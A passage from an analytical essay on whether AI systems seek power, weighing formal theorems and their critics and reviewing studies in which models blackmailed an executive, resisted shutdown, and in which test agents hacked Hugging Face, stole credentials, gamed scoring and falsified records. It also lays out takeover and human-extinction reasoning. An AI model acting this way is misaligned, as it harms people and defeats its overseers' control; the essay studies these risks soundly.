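where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and the average is over the possible reward functions. The number γ is between 0 and 1 and says how much the agent values each step compared with the one before. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward that the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit when γ is close to 1. If the rewards in the example lie evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and a single one averages 1/2. So the power of staying on is 3/4 and the power of being shut down is 1/2.

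Turner and colleagues also apply the idea to the video game Pac-Man. They keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the usual scoring with some other reward. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state, whereas a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. The best policy therefore avoids the ghosts for most rewards, including rewards that have nothing to do with eating dots.

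They also conjecture that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they haven't proved this and don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

The small example shows that an AI can keep its options open without seizing the world, so the proof falls far short of the conjecture. Suppose an AI that stays on can end up in one of three states: tending a garden, writing symphonies or ruling the world. The AI stays on three quarters of the time but rules the world only a quarter of the time, as often as it shuts itself down.

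A defender could answer that ruling the world covers many end states rather than one, because a ruler could do many different things with it. If 97 end states required control of the world and only shutdown, gardening and symphonies did not, a random reward would favour taking control 97% of the time. But that figure depends on how finely we divide the future into end states, and there is no obvious right way to do that.

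In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses this weakness against the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can never leave once it has entered. If there are 97 ways to count sheep and only three end states elsewhere, the same method shows that 97% of random rewards favour Dreamland. This would mean we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which nobody believes. If a defender replies that a sensible AI would see hardly any difference between ways of counting sheep, they concede that the number of end states isn't what matters. The original argument that most AIs would avoid shutdown depended on that number.

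### How trained systems differ from random ones

The theorems describe optimal policies for rewards that are effectively assigned at random, and nobody trains an AI that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

Thorstad shows why the shuffling matters with the example of a passer-by who meets an old lady wanting to cross the road. The passer-by values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. By the same count as before, 18 of the 24 rearrangements of these values would make a crime the favourite option. Nobody would conclude that a typical passer-by has a 75% chance of being a criminal. Adding more possible crimes would increase the number of bad rearrangements without making the passer-by any more dangerous, because upbringing doesn't assign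 values to outcomes at random.

Training doesn't do so either, though we understand it much less well than upbringing. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bring the theorems closer to real systems by considering only the goals that an AI could have learned while still performing well in training. They argued that most of these goals would favour avoiding shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, but they still had to assume that training picks among them more or less at random.

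Turner has become more cautious about the original work. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which the action that leads to more power is usually not the best one. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of the possible rewards. This can happen because power is an average across goals, so a position that is extremely useful for a few goals can have more power even if it is slightly worse for most. Someone who wants to post a letter at the corner could do more with a car, but would waste time going back for the keys. Turner has since written on the forum LessWrong that he fantasises about retracting the 2019 paper, and has complained that people cite his results as if they applied to trained systems.

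In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes a similar argument about an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an AI gives each region some weight. If it gives no weight to the region where humans live, it will strip that region of resources to supply the others. This is true, but the AI's designers choose the weights. If they gave the human region a large weight, the AI would instead strip the other regions to supply ours, by the same mathematics.

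Thorstad also objects to the idea of a "wise fool", an AI clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. Pinker has made the same objection to the paperclip story. The objection has some force against models in which an AI maximises one number and knows about nothing else. But the orthogonality thesis offers a reply, since an AI could understand why people object to dying and still not care. Thorstad accepts that this could happen, but asks defenders to argue for it rather than assume it.

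### Choosing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, another philosopher, Gallow, accepts the defenders' assumption for the sake of argument and finds that much less follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible sets of desires, and asks which choices would be rational for her.

In any one-off decision between two acts, Sia is no more likely to choose one than the other. For every set of desires that favours conquering the world over staying at home, there is a mirror-image set that favours staying at home. Sia may also care how she gets what she wants. If she loves calculating pi, she might not want to stop calculating to conquer anybody.

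With three or more options, small biases appear. Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. Let σ be the standard deviation of how much she values any one outcome, meaning roughly how far that value tends to be from its average. If an act leads to various outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the standard deviation of its expected value is

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …).

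If σ is the standard deviation of each outcome's utility, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ when the act has one certain outcome, 0.71σ when it is a toss-up between two, and 0.5σ when it has four equally likely outcomes. It shrinks because averaging over several outcomes brings the expected utility closer to the middle. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect is modest. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities that Sia chooses each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. The effect also doesn't obviously favour conquest, since the outcome of a war with humanity would be very uncertain.

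Gallow also finds that the agent is biased towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later. The second bias reproduces part of Turner's result. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Random desires are an odd thing to test, though, and could lead us to overestimate or underestimate how likely real AI is to seek power. Most of Sia's possible desires would be strange preferences among entire histories of the universe, and money would be of no special use in satisfying them. Companies train AI to write software, win customers and run projects, and more money and computers help with those tasks. Real AI systems may therefore have more reason than Sia to acquire resources. But they may also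 care about instructions and people in ways that Sia almost certainly wouldn't. Neither Turner's proofs nor Gallow's can establish which effect is larger.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that the existing accounts don't support the alarming conclusion. For example, if something promotes a goal whenever it makes success slightly more likely, then having a billion dollars promotes buying a pint of milk, but a person who wants milk doesn't need to become a billionaire to get it.

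Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not protect its goals from change. Rationality requires people to take the means to their current ends, so someone who gives up the goal of becoming a pianist and then stops practising isn't being irrational, because the goal is gone by the time the practice stops. One reader of the paper replied that AI systems may still protect their goals, because we will probably build them to judge the future by their present values, roughly as humans do. Both could be right, since an agent with no duty to keep its goals might still tend to keep them.

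### From useful to worth doing

Most of these critics accept that power is useful but deny that an agent will therefore pursue it. Thorstad separates three claims that Bostrom's thesis tends to conflate: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The extinction argument needs the third claim, but most of the evidence is for the first. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the law.

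Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the similar point that a state can want power without wanting to obliterate every rival state, since it may care at least a little about the people who live there. But states have harmed people they cared about only a little, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

At least three things have to be true before the usefulness of control becomes a reason to seize it.

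1. The goal reaches far enough into the future for control to pay off.
2. Nothing else the AI cares about, and no rule it follows, stands in the way.
3. The likely gain is worth the risk of failing.

The first and third can be put into numbers. Suppose that an AI achieves 1 unit of its goal if it cooperates and G units if it wins control. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and failure leaves it with nothing. Trying is worthwhile only if

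p × G > 1, or p > 1/G.

If taking control would let an AI achieve ten times as much, it needs a better than 10% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the AI is already close to the best it could hope for, so that control would add only 5%, it needs a better than 95% chance.

The longer an AI must wait to benefit from taking control, the larger the benefit must be to justify rebelling. Suppose winning control takes ten years and brings no benefit until then. If the AI values each year 1% less than the year before, the delay reduces the gain by only about a tenth. If it values each year half as much as the year before, the gain shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and even certain victory would have to make things about a thousand times better to be worth pursuing. So an impatient AI, or one whose goal is easy to satisfy, has much less reason to rebel, even if it doesn't care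 about people at all.

An AI's chance of succeeding if it tried to dominate us increases with its ability. An AI that would certainly lose has no reason to try, whatever it wants, but the same AI might have a reason if it could plan better and had more access to the world. Gallow warns against assuming that the drawbacks of trying shrink as intelligence rises, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and we don't know what it wants. He is right about drawbacks, but the chance of failure does fall, because a more capable agent fails less often at whatever it tries to do.

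A strict rule against harming people applies however much an AI would gain by breaking it, whereas an AI that only weighs the harm against the gain could accept the harm if the gain were large enough. LeCun prefers to build AI around fixed guardrails for this sort of reason. But a rule only works in the cases it covers, and a clever agent with a strong reason to get round it may find a case that nobody thought of.

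### A chess engine, a chatbot and a company

Stockfish, the chess engine, plays far better than any human and threatens nobody. It searches only legal chess moves, its goal ends with the game, and it can't represent the possibility that someone might unplug the computer. A faster computer would help it win, but its search doesn't include ways to get one.

On the board, however, Stockfish behaves as Omohundro would predict. In almost every game it protects its queen, captures material and takes control of the centre, although only checkmate counts. The engine therefore supports both sides of the debate. It shows that superhuman skill need not come with any ambition in the wider world, and that an agent will seek power in whatever domain it plans over if power helps it win.

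A chatbot that answers one question is also unlikely to try to take over the world, because its task is over in a minute. It could in principle give a better answer with more computers, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. But Minsky's machine would work for as long as it took and use anything it could reach. A chatbot that has to answer immediately, with the resources it already has, does not meet the first of the three conditions. If its owner gave it a bank account and told it to keep working until it found a proof, it would be a different kind of system, even with the same underlying model.

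An agent told to maximise a company's profit for ten years comes much closer to having a drive to dominate. It has time for plans that take years to work, and money, computers, political influence and staying in its job would all help it increase profit. No amount of profit would be enough to meet the goal, and unless somebody adds limits, the law matters only because fines reduce profit. If the agent really adopted that goal, it would have a reason to mislead regulators, buy up rivals and make itself hard to replace.

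Ruthless companies already do such things, and they rarely find it profitable to overthrow the government. A failed attempt would destroy the business, while a monopoly is safer and pays nearly as well. Killing everyone would be even worse for a company that needs customers. This protection depends on how the agent defines profit. People are essential if profit means selling things they want, but if it means making a number in an account as large as possible, an AI that controlled the bank could raise the number without customers. The ten-year limit also helps, because a takeover planned in year nine would leave very little time to profit from it.

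### Systems that imitate people

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that some kinds of AI would be safe even if they became very advanced, such as imitation learners, which people train to do what a human would do in the same situation. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that took over the world and then allowed extinction would therefore differ from humans in both respects and be easy to tell apart from them, while training pushes it to become harder to distinguish.

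Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments against this. In most of them, part of the system develops its own goals and takes over the rest, for example by imitating people faithfully until it has a chance to do something else. Cohen and Hutter find each of these scenarios implausible and think that anyone who proposes one should defend every step, since the training is aimed at a safe target.

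A commenter on the paper objects that nobody has ruled the world because nobody has been able to, so the roughly 117 billion people born so far can't be counted as having refused. The commenter says we have no data on what a person would do with the power to dominate everyone, and suspects that more than one in ten would take $10 trillion without other people's consent if they could get away with it. Another commenter replies that most people who came into $10 million would put it in an investment fund and enjoy it, rather than take great risks to become a million times richer, and that an AI that imitated them well would also lose interest in more power at some point.

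The objection weakens the first half of Cohen and Hutter's argument more than the second. History can't show that humans would turn down total control, but it gives some reason to think that few would want everybody dead, since even tyrants generally want subjects. An AI that imitated a tyrant well would be a disaster but would not cause extinction. It is also doubtful that a faithful imitation of a human could be a superintelligence, although a million copies working at high speed might come close. The first commenter thinks that imitators are probably safe because they would be too weak to take over, not because their motives would be good.

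Cohen and Hutter limit their reassurance to imitators. They contrast these with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, to plan over long periods and be as competent as possible. In a 2022 paper with Michael Osborne, they had argued that a sufficiently capable agent of that kind would, under plausible conditions, make human extinction likely. They therefore want regulators to restrict long-term planners without burdening imitators. The leading AI companies combine both kinds of training. They first train a model to predict human writing, which is a form of imitation, and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at finishing tasks. The more they rely on the second stage, and the longer the tasks become, the less Cohen and Hutter's reassurance applies.

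## What AI systems' behaviour says about their goals

Cohen and Hutter argue about kinds of system in general, but researchers have also seen real models misbehave, in staged tests and in one large accident. People on both sides cite the results, and at least three explanations fit most of them. A model that avoids being switched off might value staying on for its own sake. It might need to stay on to get something else it values, such as a high score, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. Or it might be following its instructions, which were to finish a job, with no mention of stopping.

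These explanations predict different behaviour. If the resistance comes from unclear instructions, clearer ones should end it. A model protecting its task should stop resisting once resistance no longer helps the task, though it might ignore an order to stop. A model that values control itself should sometimes sacrifice the task to keep control. A single case of a model resisting shutdown is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. The useful experiments change one thing, such as the wording of an order, and check whether the behaviour changes.

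Training can reward behaviour that nobody asked for, as when chicken breeders select the best layers and get aggressive hens. Training an AI system to do something is therefore very different from telling it to, though sceptics often group the two when they say that AI systems only do what people trained or told them to do.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies by giving each one control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model's instructions were to promote American industry, a goal the company was about to abandon. The model then read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in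 79%.

Lynch and colleagues then varied the scenario. When the company kept its plans and nobody was going to replace the model, blackmail almost disappeared. When they told the model that its replacement would share its goal, most models blackmailed much less often, as one would expect if they were protecting the goal. But the rate stayed well above zero, even though the shutdown no longer threatened the goal. This is the study's best evidence that the models were trying to avoid shutdown for its own sake. However, the models were trained on many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, and they may have been continuing one.

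An experiment like this can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but the percentages don't show how often a model would blackmail anyone at a real company or when it has an honest alternative. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

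Later models have done better on the same test, but a refusal in a famous test is weak evidence of what a model would do elsewhere. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about prompting models to reason more carefully about ethics, ran small-scale repeats of the blackmail scenario and a similar one about corporate espionage, and the models refused to do either. The originals had been famous for a year by then, so the models might have become more trustworthy or might just have recognised the test. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. *Narration-of-Thought* recommends using harder, less widely known scenarios.

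### Shutdown and the wording of orders

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler test on 13 models. They gave each model a list of maths problems and told it partway through that its next request for a problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, according to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

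The models had been told to solve the problems but had not been told to accept shutdown, so unclear instructions could explain all of this behaviour. When Schlatter and colleagues added a request to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

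Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, told three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to keep asking for the next problem, and the models stopped resisting. They also stopped resisting when the researchers explained that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which should have made a model that wanted to survive resist harder.

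A made-up example shows how much this should change someone's mind. Suppose that models which valued survival would have a 10% chance of complying fully after such an explanation, and models which had misunderstood their orders would have an 80% chance. Somebody who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the models valued survival at

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

In Palisade's own experiments, Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance depended partly on how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation, which confusion about the task doesn't explain. Models also obeyed the order to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. None of the three explanations predicts this, because models normally give the system prompt more weight. The models may not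 have had any stable attitude to shutdown.

Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless people intervene. But he denies that these results show they would resist even when continuing to run would cause an existential catastrophe. The test was a single task in which nobody could be hurt, and one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance, so he is right about the limits of the evidence. Still, a 2% failure rate after the strongest possible order would be worrying in a system with many copies, because 20,000 out of a million agents would carry on.

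### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think much research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, repeats the mistakes of people who tried to teach apes language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". People were astonished, but nobody had worked out how often she would produce a sensible pair of signs by chance.

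Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to confirm these findings with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded everything Nim signed and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. The other researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, hadn't tested more mundane explanations and had never said exactly what would count as language.

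Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on AI. In an often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a person through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the web on the model's behalf. A study of models cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although the models may just have been playing badly.

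They also think that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look frightening. A model ordered both to solve problems and to shut down may follow either order inconsistently. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might be just as inconsistent, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity. This fairly describes much of the Palisade experiment, but it fits Grok 4 less well, because Grok 4 often kept working after Schlatter and colleagues had told it that the order to shut down mattered more.

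Their last complaint is about words such as "willing" and "pretending". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. This is a useful warning against reading a character's motives as the model's own. But an actor's violence is staged, whereas a model that plays a hacker with access to real computers really hacks them, and the victim is harmed whether or not the model was playing a role.

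Summerfield and colleagues discuss some of the possible replies to their paper. One is that AI improves so fast that models will be obsolete by the time researchers have run every control. They agree that the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't hold in this respect, and that early publication is sometimes justified, but they think the field puts too much weight on speed. Another reply is that one example is enough to show that something can happen. They respond that when a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out, nobody can tell whether the player is cheating or made a mistake without seeing whether it keeps happening.

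Researchers also point to the reasoning that models write out before they act, which sometimes describes a plan to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues call this suggestive, but note that the written reasoning may reflect only part of what produces the answer. Some also argue that a model able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such a model poses some risk, but consider it much smaller than the risk from one that tends to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. The model's owner can do that, but everyone else then depends on what the owner wants.

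They write that they want better methods because the risk should be taken seriously. They also thank Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, for his comments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were working under "reduced safeguards" and attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model.

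OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

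It began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that the specified weakness can't be used to break into 30 to 40% of its targets. Agents given one of these targets started looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success, but believed that the test would also check how they had obtained it. So they set out to learn how the scoring worked, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the code.

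The investigators used software to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason an agent gave for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not check these labels in detail, but they fit the rest of its findings. Almost every agent sought something related to the test, and none of the categories METR reports involves ruling anyone. Two thirds also showed a broader interest in infrastructure and credentials, which are useful for many purposes. This is roughly what Bostrom's thesis predicts, although the agents' goal was only to pass a test.

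People who play down the incident can point out that this goal was narrow. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune adds that the models may not have considered their actions cheating. METR's later evidence contradicts that suggestion. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

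That is why the incident worries people who expect AI to seek control. The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail, so unclear orders can't be the main explanation for what they did. The agents developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and the investigators found small-scale tests of these methods in about 7% of the records they examined. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none tried to.

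The agents did treat some actions as off limits, however. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. An agent that had found a way to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers decided against it, although it kept using the stolen credentials. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, as opposed to fooling automated checks.

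The best evidence against a wish to survive is that some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. The group wanted to run experiments that could crash an agent or make it fail its task, and other agents asked for volunteers, sometimes insistently. Several agreed. Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their own attempt, but one still had a very large budget left when it accepted. An agent that valued its survival above everything else would have refused, as would one that cared only about its own score.

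Training may explain part of this. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to work together in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as legitimate orders. In that sense the sceptics are right that the agents did what people had trained them to do. But OpenAI hadn't trained them to attack another company. They pursued a passing grade on a test meant to measure their skill, and OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

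Of the three explanations, the incident best fits agents that take control of things because it helps with a task. One of the leading coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the test. It seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection, which an agent that wanted servers for their own sake would not have done. However, the coordinator's record ends soon afterwards.

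Some of the criticisms in *Lessons from a Chimp* do not apply to this incident. The victims were real, nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into crime, and the investigators counted how many agents took part. But there was no control group, and the investigators had to rely on other AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long records. METR says that these AI readers made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the readers had lied.

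OpenAI could easily add a control group by repeating the test in a properly sealed environment and giving some agents only solvable tasks and others impossible ones. If only the second group cheated, being unable to solve the tasks would be a large part of the cause. OpenAI could also tell some agents exactly how the scoring works. If they still broke into other systems, looking for that information would no longer explain the break-ins.

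Reports suggest that the behaviour wasn't a freak accident. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the attack and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. METR mentions reports of similar unauthorised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

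According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered neither question, and both remain open. The second matters more here, because an agent that will break into a company to pass a test may or may not be willing to hurt someone for the same reason.

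### Loss of control and extinction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, before the attack, found that models had improved in tests at capabilities an AI could use to undermine human control, including acting on their own and telling tests from real use. But it found too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control. It also said that nobody had worked out in enough detail how control would be lost. Critics make a similar point about extinction.

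*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, repeats the report's judgement that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". It adds that, in certain situations, some systems already use the limited abilities they have. The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with both statements, because the agents escaped the limits OpenAI had set but people could still stop them.

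The report defines loss of control as occurring only when one or more AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts this definition, notes that not all such cases would end in extinction or even catastrophe.

These findings are mostly relevant to premises 2 and 3, the separate goals and the motive. Suppose somebody gave premise 3 a probability of 50% and arrived at a 4% chance of extinction. If the attack persuaded them to raise premise 3 to 75%, and they changed nothing else, the total would rise to 6%. That is a substantial change, but the other premises still keep the total low.

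The attack is much weaker evidence about premise 4, the ability to take control, and almost irrelevant to premise 5. It shows that agents can break into a company's computers and organise themselves in large numbers, which would both help in a takeover. It doesn't show that they could control factories or laboratories, or survive without people to run the power stations, let alone kill everyone. Most of the coordinating agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something at OpenAI ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, and some of those wrote that they would wait for the service to come back.

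## Whether an AI indifferent to humans would let them live

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from running the world. If a later AI does take over, whether anyone survives depends on premise 5. An indifferent AI neither values nor hates people, so whether it kills us depends on what it would gain or lose by doing so.

An AI indifferent to humans might kill us because we could resist it or build a rival, because we use resources it could use, or because its industry ruins the places where we live. It might spare us because we are useful to it or because sparing us takes almost no effort or resources. An AI that cared about us even slightly would have another reason to spare us, but it would not be indifferent.

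### Reasons to kill

People who have built one superintelligence might build another. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that humans alone might stand no chance against the first one, but that a second could be a problem for it. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all forever. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with feeding that person. An AI in control could also just keep people away from the machines that make advanced chips. So the risk of a rival is a strong reason to kill people, but mainly in the early days, while the AI's hold is weak and they could still do it serious harm.

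On resources, Soares repeats a well-known line of Yudkowsky's, that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". As fuel, we are worth very little. A human body stores roughly 500 million joules, mostly in fat and protein, so 8.3 billion people hold about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which means it delivers the same amount of energy in

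4 × 10¹⁸ / 1.7 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 24 seconds.

Living things on Earth together hold about as much energy as a day or two of sunlight. Soares replies that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, and would take both as long as it got more energy out of the biosphere than it used to collect it.

The AI could also kill us without wanting anything we have. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Christiano, commenting on Soares' essay, thinks fast-growing industry would be much more likely to wreck the climate first, as in the waste-heat example.

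### Sparing the Earth a little sunlight

Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible say that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. The Sun shines in all directions and the Earth is small and far away. If r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the share of sunlight it intercepts is

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

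or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI could leave a gap in its collectors for the Earth and keep practically everything else.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), replies that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had $170 billion, and that the same tiny share of his fortune comes to $77. Arnault wouldn't miss $77 and could easily spend it on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but he won't send it to you just because you ask. Whether he spends the money depends much more on whether he wants to than on how rich he is.

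Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people to live, it wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. Human bodies together use about 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

This is a good reply to the argument from size, but the comparison with Arnault leaves out the difference between refusing a gift and taking something. He won't send a stranger $77, but he also wouldn't kill the stranger to get it, and the AI would be taking our sunlight. That difference matters to people because they care a little about strangers, or at least about the rules against killing them. An AI with no such concern would consider only that one plan left it slightly richer. So the comparison works for an AI that doesn't care about us at all, and there is some doubt about whether an AI would be like that.

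The argument also assumes that the AI wants all the sunlight it can get. Yudkowsky expects this mainly for commercial reasons. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious. His example is a 2024 hacking test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret text. The software failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and made it output the text.

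That shows persistence at a task, which falls short of wanting to enclose the Sun. An easygoing AI that took over could stay in charge by stopping companies from building a more ambitious one. But an easygoing AI is less likely to take over in the first place, so whichever AI does take over probably wants a lot.

### Caring a very small amount

Soares and Christiano argued in 2023 about whether an AI might care slightly about humans, in the comments on Soares' essay about why an AI would kill us and on a second essay, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano agrees that a takeover would be terrible and gives it about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he objects to the claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

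He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of what the AI would lose by sparing us comes from delay, since industry would have to grow a little more slowly to keep the Earth livable. He thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. An AI that wanted to settle space would lose a few galaxies by waiting, because the expansion of the universe carries some permanently out of reach every year. But this happens over billions of years, so a month's delay would lose far less than a billionth of what the AI could otherwise reach.

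Letting humans live would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even a faint preference for it would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would pay far more than that to help aliens, to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

People care a little about what animals and other weaker creatures want, and he thinks we spend well over a millionth of our resources on it. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we have seen, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would care a million times less than people do, especially since developers train AI systems to imitate people and to be kind to them.

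He is probably right about the amount. A millionth of the world's yearly output is roughly $110 million, and Andrew Deutz and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world spent at least $124 billion a year on protecting nature. Much of that money goes to saving species and landscapes, which isn't quite the same as giving a particular animal what it wants, but people still clearly care about more than a millionth's worth.

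But people also drove the passenger pigeon extinct and are still clearing the forests where gorillas live. People save an animal only when they care about it more than about what they would have to give up. They spend about a thousandth of their income on nature, and leaving wild animals all the land they need would cost much more than that. If sparing humans took a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI could care a million times less than we do and still let us live. Our treatment of animals is therefore less discouraging than it looks, provided that sparing humans really would take so little.

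An AI might have to give up much more to spare humans just after taking over than it would later, because it has only one planet and may have enemies. Christiano thinks war between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a system that moves a few days faster than its rival could end up with a much larger share of everything.

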